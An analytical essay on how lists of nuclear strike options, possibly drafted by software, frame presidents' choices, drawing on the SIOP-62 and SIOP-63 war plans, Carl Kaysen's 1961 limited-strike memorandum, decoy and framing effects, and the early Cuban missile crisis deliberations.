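# How machine-generated option menus could frame leaders' nuclear choices

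## How nuclear options reach a president and how a list can steer the choice

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, but officers, officials and lawyers prepare possible strikes in advance. In a crisis, the president picks one of these, asks for something else, or holds fire. An option menu is the list of actions presented to a leader, together with its order, wording and estimates of consequences. The option writer is the person, staff or software that decides what goes on the list and how to describe it.

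Public debate about nuclear command mostly concerns the person with the authority to launch. The menu of options that person receives gets less attention, although a leader with little time and little practice relies on it heavily. Software can now draft military options, so it matters whether a machine-written menu would widen or narrow what a leader considers. That depends a good deal on how menus written by people already work.

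### Who gives the order and who writes the options

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The Defense Department reaffirmed this authority in 2024. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Officers must obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

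On paper, the options start with the president. Each new president either keeps a predecessor's employment guidance or issues new guidance. This classified document states what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense turns it into more detailed guidance, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns that into instructions for the military commands. Planners then choose targets and match weapons to them by yield, range and accuracy. Lawyers check throughout the process that every option complies with the law of armed conflict.

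The "Black Book" contains the president's nuclear strike options, and a military aide carries it near the president in the briefcase known as the football. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, keeps the plans current. For example, Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that if Russia dismantles some missile silos under a treaty, planners take those targets out of the strike.

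A president who opens the book therefore sees the result of a long series of other people's decisions. The president set the aims, and planners settled how many strikes there are, how large each one is and where one stops and the next begins. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a fast decision, and officials cut it down to a simpler set of attack options, which a former aide to Bill Clinton likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". This made the book usable, but it also meant that somebody decided which differences between strikes a president no longer needed to see. The contents are still changing. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war, as saying that the Pentagon is increasing the nuclear options available to the president.

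### Three phases, in minutes or in days

In 2018 Congress called for a study of ways to give the president more time for a nuclear decision, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, carried it out. For the resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) drew on 33 interviews with people who knew the system, then tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They describe many of their conclusions as subjective, but the report is the fullest unclassified account of where the options enter the process.

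Any decision to use nuclear weapons can be divided into three phases. The first is situation assessment, which uses satellites, radars, intelligence and field reports to work out what has happened and what the adversary intends. The second is developing and evaluating courses of action, the military term for worked-out ways of reaching an objective. The third is direction of the force, which means sending an authenticated order to the crews who would carry it out. All three rely on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which a government directs its nuclear forces.

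Chambers and colleagues think leaders would move back and forth between assessing the situation and looking at options, because a better understanding of events changes which responses fit. They reject the more common description of these phases as a straight line from warning to launch. A nuclear strike is one possible result, but not the presumed one. Nuclear courses of action would make up a small part of "a vast menu of options" that also includes diplomacy, economic measures and conventional force.

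How much of that vast menu a president would see depends on the time available. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take half as long. Detecting the attack, assessing it and transmitting an order all take up part of that time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. With so little time, the president would most likely choose from preplanned options, which are strike plans that STRATCOM has finished before the crisis and that crews can execute on order. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on these options over a conference call, and some of the president's closest advisers might not be on it.

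With more time, planners can change a preplanned option during a crisis or build a new one, which is called adaptive planning. People with experience of the process told Knight-Boyle that STRATCOM can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but that a crisis would not leave time to build one needing hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. This is partly because of legal review, which planners speed up but do not skip. Lawyers and planning teams at STRATCOM, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office all look at a new plan before the president gets it. Chambers and colleagues add that the regional commands, which would be fighting the conventional war, are less prepared to plan with nuclear weapons because they have given such planning low priority since the Cold War.

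So a president with only minutes has to use a list that other people finished earlier, without knowing what crisis it would be used in, while a president with days can send the list back. The IDA study also ranks the circumstances that might require a prompt nuclear decision by likelihood. It judges a massive attack that threatens to destroy US forces before they can fire to be the least likely, though the most dangerous. The most likely is a response to an adversary's nuclear use in a regional war, where the pressure would build over hours or a few days. A third case, striking an enemy's nuclear forces before they are used, could fall anywhere between the two. If that ranking is right, staff in the most likely crisis would write or rewrite much of the menu as events unfolded, and drafting software would have the most room to help or to steer the choice.

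According to the study, most of those likely to advise a president on nuclear use have had minimal exposure to the process. An adviser who has never seen a list of strike options would have trouble noticing what is missing from one. Chambers and colleagues recommend exercises for senior advisers and a handbook, written before any crisis, that would record, among other things, which types of response the president would or would not be likely to consider. Recording these preferences should save time, but it would also decide part of the menu in advance.

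The study lists groupthink, information overload and cognitive biases among the causes of miscalculation, but sets them aside because Congress had asked about time. It also reports that by 2019 the Air Force was leading the development of a decision-support tool for the president. The study says the tool would give a picture of the situation, and does not describe it as writing options.

### Ways a list can steer a choice

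The most obvious way a list can steer the choice is by leaving options out. The president is not bound by the Black Book and may wait for an attack to land or ask for something outside it. But it is hard to order an action in ten minutes if nobody has planned it. Planners can also omit options without meaning to. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he sometimes ran his staff through scenarios that were not in the planning guidance. He worried that people find it comfortable to plan for what they expect to happen.

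The option writer can also group several actions into one option, so that the leader must take all of them or none. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) of 1960, the first to combine the US armed services' separate nuclear war plans, grouped targets in the Soviet Union and China in this way.

The order of options matters because readers' attention fades. They consider the first option fully, and it shapes how they read the rest, but they may only glance at the last. In a related effect called anchoring, the first number or proposal people see influences their later judgements. Twenty warheads may look restrained to someone who has just read about two hundred, but the same number may look reckless after an option that uses only one.

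Framing occurs when the way the same options are described changes which one a person chooses. A leader might approve a strike when told it is expected to spare nine-tenths of a city's people, but balk when told it is expected to kill a tenth of them. Knight-Boyle offers a historical case. On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president, Harry Truman read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, the director of the atomic bomb project. Its opening sentence presented the bomb as a likely decisive factor in winning the war sooner and saving American lives. Further on, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and that the first elements of a specially trained air group were about to leave for their overseas base.

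The memorandum also illustrates a default, a course that goes ahead unless the leader stops it. In those passages, Groves did not ask Truman whether to use the bomb. Some historians conclude that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it. The memorandum only partly supports that conclusion, because it shows how Groves presented the matter but cannot show that a neutral version would have led to a different outcome. Knight-Boyle herself insists that Truman could have prevented the bombings and chose not to.

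Two more effects depend on comparison. The compromise effect is the tendency to favour an option more when it sits between two extremes. A decoy is an option that people rarely choose but that makes another look better. One drastic proposal can produce both effects by making the next most drastic option look moderate and placing it in the middle of the range.

The best-known recent example is non-nuclear. After Iranian-led violence in Iraq in late 2019, US military officials gave Donald Trump a menu of responses. Business Insider, summarising *New York Times* reporting, said these included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq, as well as killing Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander. The officials considered killing him the most extreme option and did not expect Trump to choose it. According to the account Firstpost carried, Pentagon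 officials have often offered presidents improbable options since 2001 to make the others more palatable.

On 28 December Trump rejected the Soleimani option and approved strikes on a militia, as he would if the option had worked as a decoy. A few days later, after watching television footage of the attack on the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose it. The first decision is weak evidence of a decoy effect, since Trump might have preferred the militia strikes on any list. Testing for that effect requires experiments that show the extreme option to some people and not to others. The second decision is more instructive because it shows that officials who list an action as a decoy are still offering it, and that a leader's mood can change before the list does.

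### The cost of leaving something out

A little notation helps to keep these effects apart. Let A be the set of everything the leader could do, and M the menu, which contains some of A. Give each action a value: how well it would serve the leader's own aims, judged with full knowledge of the consequences. The leader chooses one action from M. Then:

cost of omission = value of the best action in A − value of the action chosen from M

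Suppose an adversary has fired one nuclear weapon at an ally's air base. The values below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Possible action | Invented value | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike on the units that fired | 70 | No |
| Blockade with an ultimatum | 55 | No |
| One nuclear weapon on a remote military site | 40 | Yes |
| Ten nuclear weapons on air bases | 25 | Yes |
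| Attack on all the adversary's nuclear forces | 5 | Yes |

A careful leader reads the three listed actions and picks the single weapon, worth 40. The best action in A was worth 70, so the loss is 30. The leader made no mistake, since the single weapon was the best action listed, and could not have detected the loss from the page.

The same three actions can be presented differently. The ten-weapon strike now comes first, labeled "proportionate response", and the single weapon becomes a "symbolic demonstration". The attack on all nuclear forces stays at the bottom, where it makes ten weapons look measured. If the leader now picks the ten-weapon strike, the cost rises to 70 − 25 = 45, although M has not changed.

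The formula, then, lumps two losses together, and it is worth splitting them:

cost = (best in A − best in M) + (best in M − action chosen)

In the example, the first bracket is 70 − 40 = 30 and the second is 40 − 25 = 15. Only the first is due to omission, while the second comes from order, wording and comparison. The two need different fixes. Adding the conventional strike to the menu would correct the first, but a leader misled by the labels might still pass over it. If the labels were made neutral instead, that would correct the second, but the menu would still omit the conventional strike.

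No one could use any of this to grade a real menu, because nobody in a crisis knows the values, advisers would disagree about them, and A could not be written out in full.

That last point is also the main defence of option writers. No leader can examine every action, so somebody has to select, and a longer list is not always better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each option takes two minutes to understand and the leader has eight. The leader can then consider only four options. If the list has twenty and the conventional strike is fifteenth, the best action is in M but the leader runs out of time before reaching it. A good staff would help the leader by cutting the list to four and keeping that strike among them. Carter's complaint about the original Black Book was roughly that it gave a leader too much to take in.

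Some actions should also be left off the list. Lawyers review strike plans to keep unlawful ones from reaching the president. After Soleimani's death, Friend, Karlin and DeJonge Schulman (2020) argued in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* that bad military options should not reach any president, whoever holds the office. In their view, the mistake that December was putting too much on the list. But a leader generally cannot tell from the shortened list whether a cut was wise or harmful. To find out, the leader has to ask the option writer what was removed and why, which also takes time.

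### Other nuclear states

Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compared how all nine nuclear-armed states authorise nuclear use and found two broad types. In the presidential type (the United States, France and Russia), authority rests clearly with one elected person, though by one authoritative account the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together. In the parliamentary type (Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel), a prime minister usually holds the authority but would be less likely to decide alone. Pakistan is furthest from sole authority, with a committee of civilians and officers that seeks consensus and can fall back on a majority vote. China and North Korea fit neither type. China's nuclear forces answer to its Central Military Commission, though Lewis and Tertrais think the decision would probably be Xi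 Jinping's alone. North Korean law reserves the final order to the supreme leader.

With a committee, someone still writes the options, but more people read the list, and some of them may know what is missing. Much less is public about who drafts the options in these countries. The French president also has a satchel, for instance, but its contents are unknown.

Britain is a partial exception, because the outline of one of its menus is public. Each prime minister writes Letters of Last Resort, which instruct the commanders of the four missile submarines. Lewis and Tertrais record that the choices given to past prime ministers have included committing the forces, not committing them, placing the submarine under allied command, and telling the commander to make the most reasonable choice. A prime minister who picks the last option leaves the decision to the commander, who would have no list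 of options.

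## The first US nuclear war plan and the attempts to write alternatives, 1960–1962

Before 1960, each major US military command wrote its own plans for nuclear war. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, planned about half the scheduled strikes, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned the other half. Several commanders often wanted to hit the same target, and their forces could get in one another's way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, tried to fix this with conferences and coordination centres in England and Hawaii, but too many conflicts remained. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), called SIOP-62 after the 1962 fiscal year, put the strikes into a single schedule.

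### How the planners built SIOP-62

A study group under Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey compared three kinds of attack: on military sites alone, on cities and industry alone, and on a combination called the "optimum mix". The group found shortcomings in attacking only military sites or only cities, but no major ones in the mix, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the text of a later briefing for President Kennedy. President Eisenhower approved the mix as the basis for the plan in February 1960, before anyone had drawn up the target list, and required at least a 75 per cent assurance of getting a weapon to each target. The study had placed a blend between two flawed extremes, the layout that produces the compromise effect. But the published documents do not show why Eisenhower chose the mix, and the study's reasoning may simply have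 convinced him.

In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs turned this decision into a targeting policy with two objectives. US forces were to destroy or neutralise the nuclear forces and main control centres of the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and to do a set level of damage to their cities and industry. The Chiefs assigned the drafting of the plan to General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC), who assembled a staff from all the services at his headquarters near Omaha. The staff had four months and numbered about 300 people at its largest, according to SAC's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). When the staff's policy committee disagreed, the decision fell to Power, who also commanded the largest force in the plan.

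The staff began with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. One weapon could often destroy several neighbouring installations, so the planners needed only about 1,060 aim points, which they called desired ground zeros. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a White House memorandum criticising the plan, says the planners divided about five million points among the targets according to importance and placed the aim points to destroy as many targets as possible in each cluster. They then assigned the most important aim points to the forces most likely to survive and reach their targets.

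Much of the plan's destructiveness came from the assurance standard. Kaysen reported that a weapon in the plan had, on average, a 56.8 per cent chance of delivery. If weapons sent to the same aim point succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.568)ⁿ

That gives 57 per cent for one weapon, 81 per cent for two and 92 per cent for three. Eisenhower's minimum of 75 per cent would need two weapons, but the planners averaged about 85 per cent. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that they may have sought as much as 97 per cent for the 200 most important aim points, which on these figures takes five weapons each. The formula is only a rough guide, because the odds varied widely between missiles and aircraft. But it shows why a cautious planner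 who doubts that weapons will arrive sends several to each target, most of which do arrive if the attack goes well.

The planners also counted only blast damage, leaving out fire and radiation. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders complained, since counting those effects would have allowed fewer weapons. A single bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki, but the plan's standards called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a Soviet city of the same size, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Eisenhower reportedly said later that the plan frightened "the devil out of me". The Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary nevertheless approved it on 2 December 1960, and it took effect the following April.

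### Fourteen options for one attack

At Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-62 on 13 September 1961, the briefer told him that the plan had 14 options. Option 1 would launch the alert force, 1,004 aircraft and missiles that carried 1,685 weapons and stood ready for immediate launch. Options 2 to 13 would add whatever crews could prepare in up to 14 hours. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours of preparation and would use the whole force, 2,244 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

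All 14 options drew on the same target list. With more preparation time, US forces would hit more of the list and hit parts of it harder, but a president could not change the aim of the war by choosing a different option. Kaysen wrote that the options "do not refer to alternative strategies". His figures for the plan differ from the briefer's, although he wrote only eight days before the briefing.

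| | Briefing, 13 September | Kaysen, 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 14 | 16 |
| Aircraft and missiles in alert force | 1,004 | 874 |
| Weapons in alert force | 1,685 | 1,447 |
| Aircraft and missiles in full force | 2,244 | 2,258 or 2,338 |
| Weapons in full force | 3,267 | 3,423 |
| Aim points | 1,060 | 1,077 |

The two lists match up to Option 13, at 14 hours of preparation. They differ in length because Kaysen then listed separate steps for 20 hours, 28 hours and full strategic warning, which the briefer apparently merged into Option 14. The other differences probably arose because the underlying papers had different dates, and the planners kept amending the plan as new missiles entered service and old aircraft left. Kaysen's alert figures seem old, since Unredacted cites a Navy message from April 1961 that already gave the alert force 1,706 weapons. Kaysen took both of his totals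 for the full force from one military paper, which did not explain why they differed. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, adds a third count of aim points, 1,043, from SAC's own history of the plan. It is harder to explain why the Navy message gave the alert force 725 aim points and Kaysen gave it 480, but they may have treated air defence sites differently.

The death estimates show how little the options differed in substance. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the alert force would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population, or about 80 million people, and the full force 54 per cent. Unredacted puts the full-force toll at 108 million out of 217 million, but 54 per cent of 217 million is about 117 million, so one of these numbers must be wrong. In China the full force would kill about 104 million. Kaysen's figure for the alert force, 10 per cent of the Chinese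 population, implies about 65 million. By these estimates, the smallest option would have killed around 145 million people in the two countries, and the largest between 210 and 220 million. The estimates counted fallout deaths only for the first 72 hours.

Kennedy could also remove targets from the attack. The plan included options to spare any or all of the Soviet Union's East European allies, except for air defence sites, and with enough notice those as well. He could launch the attack in retaliation or pre-emptively, on warning that a Soviet attack was coming. The briefer said commanders also had enough control over their forces to hold back strikes on a type of target in any area, including direct attacks on cities. Sparing China would have depended on this cruder method. The head of the Marine Corps had already objected that the plan treated all communist countries alike, whether or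 not they had joined the war. Major William Y. Smith (1961) noted in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, his summary of Kaysen's memorandum, that nobody could selectively hold back parts of the alert force once it had taken off.

The briefer then argued against using any of these exceptions. He said the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that carrying out only part of it meant accepting "grave risks".

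He had serious reasons. Early weapons would destroy the outer air defences so that later bombers could get through. If a president removed the early strikes, the later crews would meet defences that their orders assumed were gone. The planners had timed the flights to keep aircraft clear of one another's explosions and could not quickly rework the schedule after the order. Most bombers and missiles held back might not survive a Soviet attack. After such an attack, with bases and communications in ruins, officers would need simple orders, and the planners feared that too many options would confuse them.

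The briefer also made arguments about politics and values. He doubted that the Soviet leadership could tell an attack on military targets from an attack on everything, because about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military and many lay near cities. For the same reason, he said, sparing cities would still leave many millions dead and had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

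That may well have been true of an attack on all 800 military aim points. But the briefer compared the full plan only with the same plan minus its cities, and did not consider an attack on 80 or 100 aim points. In terms of the earlier formula, he defended the menu M because its items were hard to separate, but the main loss may have come from the options the planners had left out of M.

Six days after the briefing, Kennedy's military representative, General Maxwell Taylor, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer* to separate the controls that already existed from those that might come later. Where planners said that flexibility would reduce military effectiveness, he also asked whether the loss was "so serious as practically to eliminate the option". This was the weak point in the planners' argument, because a less effective option is still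 an option, and whether to accept the loss is a political decision.

The claim that the plan worked only as a whole was largely accurate for the schedule in Omaha that September, since nobody could have safely separated its parts in an afternoon. But that was because the planners had built the schedule for one large attack, under a policy that a previous president had approved. The briefer presented the plan's inflexibility as a property of the weapons, which made an earlier choice about war aims look like a technical limit.

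### Kaysen's smaller attack

Kaysen was a Harvard economist who had been at the White House for about a month. He later told interviewers for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues dealt with specific issues and did not think of themselves as makers of doctrine. The issue in September 1961 was Berlin. In June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded a German peace treaty by December that would change West Berlin's status, and in August the Berlin Wall went up.

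US plans for Berlin called for ground operations of increasing size to reopen access to the city. Kaysen asked what would happen if Soviet forces beat back an American push of three divisions. The next step available was SIOP-62. "Will the President be ready to take it?" he wrote. The plan's alert force alone would kill more than a third of the Soviet population. The attack's size would also warn the Soviet leadership, so some Soviet weapons would launch and probably hit American and European cities.

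Kaysen also worried about false alarms. If a misread signal led SAC to launch its bombers, they would fly for about six hours to a line they could not cross without a further order. If the president then called them back, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could launch again. The bombers still in reserve might have the wrong targets, since the planners had given them places to hit after the first wave. Kaysen feared that with US forces weakened in this way, leaders might refuse to accept that an alarm was false. The plan's design would then influence how they read the evidence before they chose an option.

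Kaysen traced the plan's rigidity to several beliefs among military planners. They expected the Soviet Union to attack cities whatever the United States did, and to launch some weapons however well the United States struck. He thought they also measured victory by which country came out relatively ahead, even if both lost a large share of their people. He objected that they gave no real thought to whether American targeting might affect Soviet targeting. He also reported a concern that he said planners rarely voiced, and it is a stronger argument for a short menu than the arguments about bombers and corridors. A surprise attack might destroy most US forces and cut the survivors off from their commanders, and crews with only one plan would at least know what to do.

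Kaysen then sketched an option of his own, a surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases that they would use on the way, and 16 aim points at sites for intercontinental missiles, 88 in all. US missiles were too few and too unreliable for the job, so the attack would depend on bombers. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 aim points. Kaysen assumed that 21 of these were close enough to another aim point for one aircraft to hit both:

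88 − 26 − 21 = 41 bombers

Kaysen raised the number of aircraft to 55 to allow for losing a quarter of them on the way. They would spread out, cross the Soviet border at low altitude and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not much more than half a million. Most of the US force would stay in reserve, and Washington would tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

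If the estimate was roughly right, Kaysen, an outsider with a month's experience, had greatly widened the menu by finding an action that would kill less than one per cent as many people as the smallest option in the official plan. His paper also contained a draft request that would have improved the official planners' work by asking them for confidence levels, a range of results and American casualties, which official assessments customarily left out.

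The raid was still a plan for starting a nuclear war, and it rested on weak assumptions. Kaysen called the loss rate "quite arbitrary", and it included no losses to Soviet air defences. Even if the rate was right, 41 was only the average number of bombers that would arrive. If each of the 55 bombers had an independent 75 per cent chance of arriving, there was about a 40 per cent chance that fewer than 41 would. Kaysen allowed for at most eight Soviet intercontinental missile sites, and the United States could target only four of them at the time. Soviet bombers might move to other bases, and Soviet missile submarines might be at sea.

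Europe was even more exposed. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, a collection of government documents, includes an intelligence estimate from 21 September 1961. The estimate lowered the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers to between 10 and 25, which helped Kaysen's case, although Air Force intelligence dissented and put the figure at about 50. But it also put 250 to 300 medium-range launchers in service, most of them within range of NATO countries. The western Soviet Union alone had about 75 sites for them, some still under construction. Kaysen appears to have counted only 25 aim points for these missiles, though censors have removed the sentence that would show whether he did. He proposed to hit the missiles after the first wave, or to threaten Soviet cities to deter the leadership from using them.

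He acknowledged much of this. He wrote that even a few megatons reaching American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago. That is below the minimum of 16 million US casualties he gave for SIOP-62, so a partly failed raid might still have been less bad than the official plan. But if the Soviet Union had detected the raid early, it could have launched nearly its whole force at the United States.

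Kaysen's framing of the decision in the memorandum is more worrying. He argued that the choice might be between "go" and SIOP-62, rather than between "go" and "no-go". A raid that killed half a million people looked moderate next to a plan that would kill over a hundred million. That comparison makes sense for a president who has already decided on nuclear war, but for one who has not, SIOP-62 works as a decoy, and the comparison leaves out accepting defeat on the ground or returning to negotiation.

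Kennedy had already shown an interest in striking first. On 27 July he told the Joint Chiefs that the critical point was being able to use nuclear weapons at a crucial moment before the Soviet Union did, and asked whether he could make that decision without alerting the enemy. The danger in adding an option that looks usable is that a leader may be more willing to choose it, and a small first strike might have appealed to Kennedy more than the huge one he already had.

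Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the memorandum on 19 September, along with questions to ask Power. Some of them clearly came from Kaysen, according to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001). The questions included whether US forces could leave cities, government centres, China or Eastern Europe out of an attack, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. Power met Kennedy the next day. He said that there might be many more Soviet missiles in areas the United States had not photographed, and that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. The short surviving note of the meeting does not mention Kaysen's proposed raid.

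General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied on 11 October. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and agreed that flexibility was desirable, but said US forces could not yet survive an attack well enough to provide much of it. He said the next plan would offer more flexibility. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack. Burr also describes the raid as a strike on a handful of intercontinental missiles. This understates its size, since 72 of the 88 aim points were bomber bases. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on Berlin six days after Lemnitzer's reply.

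### Five options from the same planners

Civilians in the Pentagon had been asking for a different plan since the spring. In May 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, sent commanders a memorandum drafted by Daniel Ellsberg. Gilpatric and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted options that kept forces in reserve, spared cities and government centres, and left one or more countries out of the attack. Under a draft policy from that summer, an option against military forces was to be added to SIOP-62 by 1 November.

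The commanders replied that they also wanted flexibility, but that the means to avoid civilian centres did not yet exist. They listed the flexibility they thought they already had, such as recalling bombers or exempting a country. Power considered the old guidance good enough for the new plan, and in July he proposed to keep using it if no other guidance arrived by August.

The Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha wanted a much smaller target list and a reserve force. The Pacific commander's representative complained that the planners simply found a use for every weapon they had. When the Navy ran its own war game of SIOP-62, Power rejected the conclusions and objected that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped his staff's own hand-played games and had the material destroyed, and the Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from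 games of current plans. The plans contained real secrets, but the ban also left fewer outsiders able to check the option writers' work.

On 30 October 1961, planners in Omaha received new guidance, much of it redrafted by McNamara's aide Alain Enthoven. It divided targets into three tasks. Task I was to destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces without attacking national military command centres. Task II added other military targets outside major cities. Task III covered military forces in cities, plus selected industry and government centres. The guidance combined these tasks into five attack options, which the planners had to turn into a working plan.

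| Option | When the United States would use it | Tasks carried out | Forces held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Pre-emptively | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| II | Pre-emptively | I and II | Those for Task III |
| III | On warning of an attack under way | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | On warning of an attack under way | I and II | Those for Task III |
| V | On warning of an attack under way | I, II and III | None |

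A president could also exempt China or any East European country under each option. For the first time, the numbered options on the menu represented different kinds of war. McNamara hoped that if the United States visibly spared cities at first and kept the forces to destroy them later, the Soviet leadership would have a reason to do the same. SAC's historian fairly observed that no one knew whether the Soviets would.

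This is also the best available test of the claim that the plan could only work as a whole. Once the guidance required five options, the same staff, with mostly the same kinds of aircraft and missiles, built them in about eight months. SIOP-62 was therefore rigid partly because of what its guidance had required. But the work was also difficult, and nobody could have done it in the middle of the Berlin crisis. For each of 1,712 aircraft, the planners had to choose a target, check the defences, plot a route, estimate the odds and start again if the odds were poor, and the same aircraft could have different targets under different options. The staff recorded each flight on machine-readable cards, sent the cards to the commands for detailed flight plans, and then used a computer to find flights that would reach their targets at conflicting times. They had no extra people, so they worked longer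 days.

The new plan was no smaller than the old one, SIOP-62. When it took effect on 1 August 1962, commanders had committed 3,419 weapons to it, compared with the 3,267 given in Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-62. The new figure excluded forces under NATO's commander in Europe that would strike in coordination with the plan.

One reason is that some options in the guidance covered fewer kinds of target but required almost as much damage to each. The guidance called for a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and similar targets. As Burr points out, that still meant several weapons for each aim point. The guidance set no upper limit on damage and required planners to achieve as much as possible with the available forces. For Task III, they had to set aside enough weapons to do significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and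 Chinese cities.

Under the guidance, planners were also to favour Option V, the largest attack, if the options competed for forces. There was a sound military reason for this, since Option V was the response to the threat that planners feared most, a large surprise attack. But the smaller options got whatever effort was left. Planners programmed forces for Option III last, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. The ranking affected even the plan's layout. In the outline printed in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *General Format for SIOP-63* (1962), Option V had its own volume of strike assignments, while the other four options shared one.

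The Joint Chiefs had also set limits on how much radiation from fallout could reach friendly, neutral and East European countries. The planners cut the size of weapons and raised the height of explosions as far as they could, but under some conditions the doses still exceeded the limits. The Chiefs told them to keep trying and had their own staff review the limits.

According to SAC's history, SIOP-63 offered as many as 4,000 courses of action. The history does not explain the count, but a few yes-or-no choices can produce large numbers. Five options, each with a separate choice to strike or spare China and each of six East European countries, give 5 × 2⁷ = 640 combinations. If a president can also choose to use only SAC and missile submarines, that doubles to 1,280. Almost all of these combinations come from removing flights from the same planned set. A president who wanted to use two weapons,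 or to hit 88 aim points with no warning, might not have found that option among the 4,000.

It was also doubtful that anyone could carry out the finer choices. A president needs working communications with a force to hold part of it back during a nuclear war, and Strategic Air Command's historian expected an attack to badly damage or destroy those communications. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's deputy until early 1962, preferred to rely on commanders in the field to do their best with what they had.

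McNamara accepted SIOP-63 after a briefing in June 1962, and later praised Power's staff. Two of his advisers had told him beforehand that the planners had followed the guidance and that he would not need to reject their work. He asked for tables showing the weapons, expected damage and casualties under each option. The State Department's *Editorial Note* gives his deadline as 1 October, two months after the plan took effect. In November the Joint Chiefs told him that the guidance for the following year's plan needed only minor changes. SIOP-63 shaped US war plans until the mid-1970s. By then, Richard Nixon had become the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options.

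Kennedy was briefed on SIOP-63 on 14 September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis. Lemnitzer sent him the briefing book eight days later, but suggested that the Joint Chiefs keep it in their war room when Kennedy was not using it. He explained that the plan changed often and that a messenger could bring the book to the White House in a few minutes.

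## How the options were drawn up in the Cuban missile crisis

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that a US spy plane had photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while he and a group of advisers, later called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), argued over what to do. He taped many of their meetings, and nobody else in the room knew, except perhaps his brother Robert, the attorney general. The tapes show how the menu of options developed from its first draft.

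Most of the options were non-nuclear: air strikes, an invasion, a blockade, or a message to Khrushchev or to Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro. The danger was that they might escalate. McNamara expected any attack on Cuba to bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world, and Kennedy worried most about Berlin. On 19 October he told the Joint Chiefs that if the Soviet Union took West Berlin in reply to a strike on Cuba, his only alternative would be "to fire nuclear weapons", according to an exchange quoted by History News Network.

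Nuclear use in Cuba itself came up only in passing. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18*, McNamara told General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that an operational missile in Cuba would mean having to "go nuclear". The notes are a 1976 summary of transcripts that no longer seem to exist, so the wording may be inexact.

### The plans on the shelf

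The Atlantic Command already had three plans for attacking Cuba, which Elizabeth Cohn describes in a chapter of *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992). OPLAN 312 covered air strikes, from a strike on a single anti-aircraft missile site to a large-scale attack. OPLANs 314 and 316 were invasion plans, and OPLAN 316 allowed less time between the first air strikes and the landing. Planners had considered a blockade only as an addition to a strike or an invasion.

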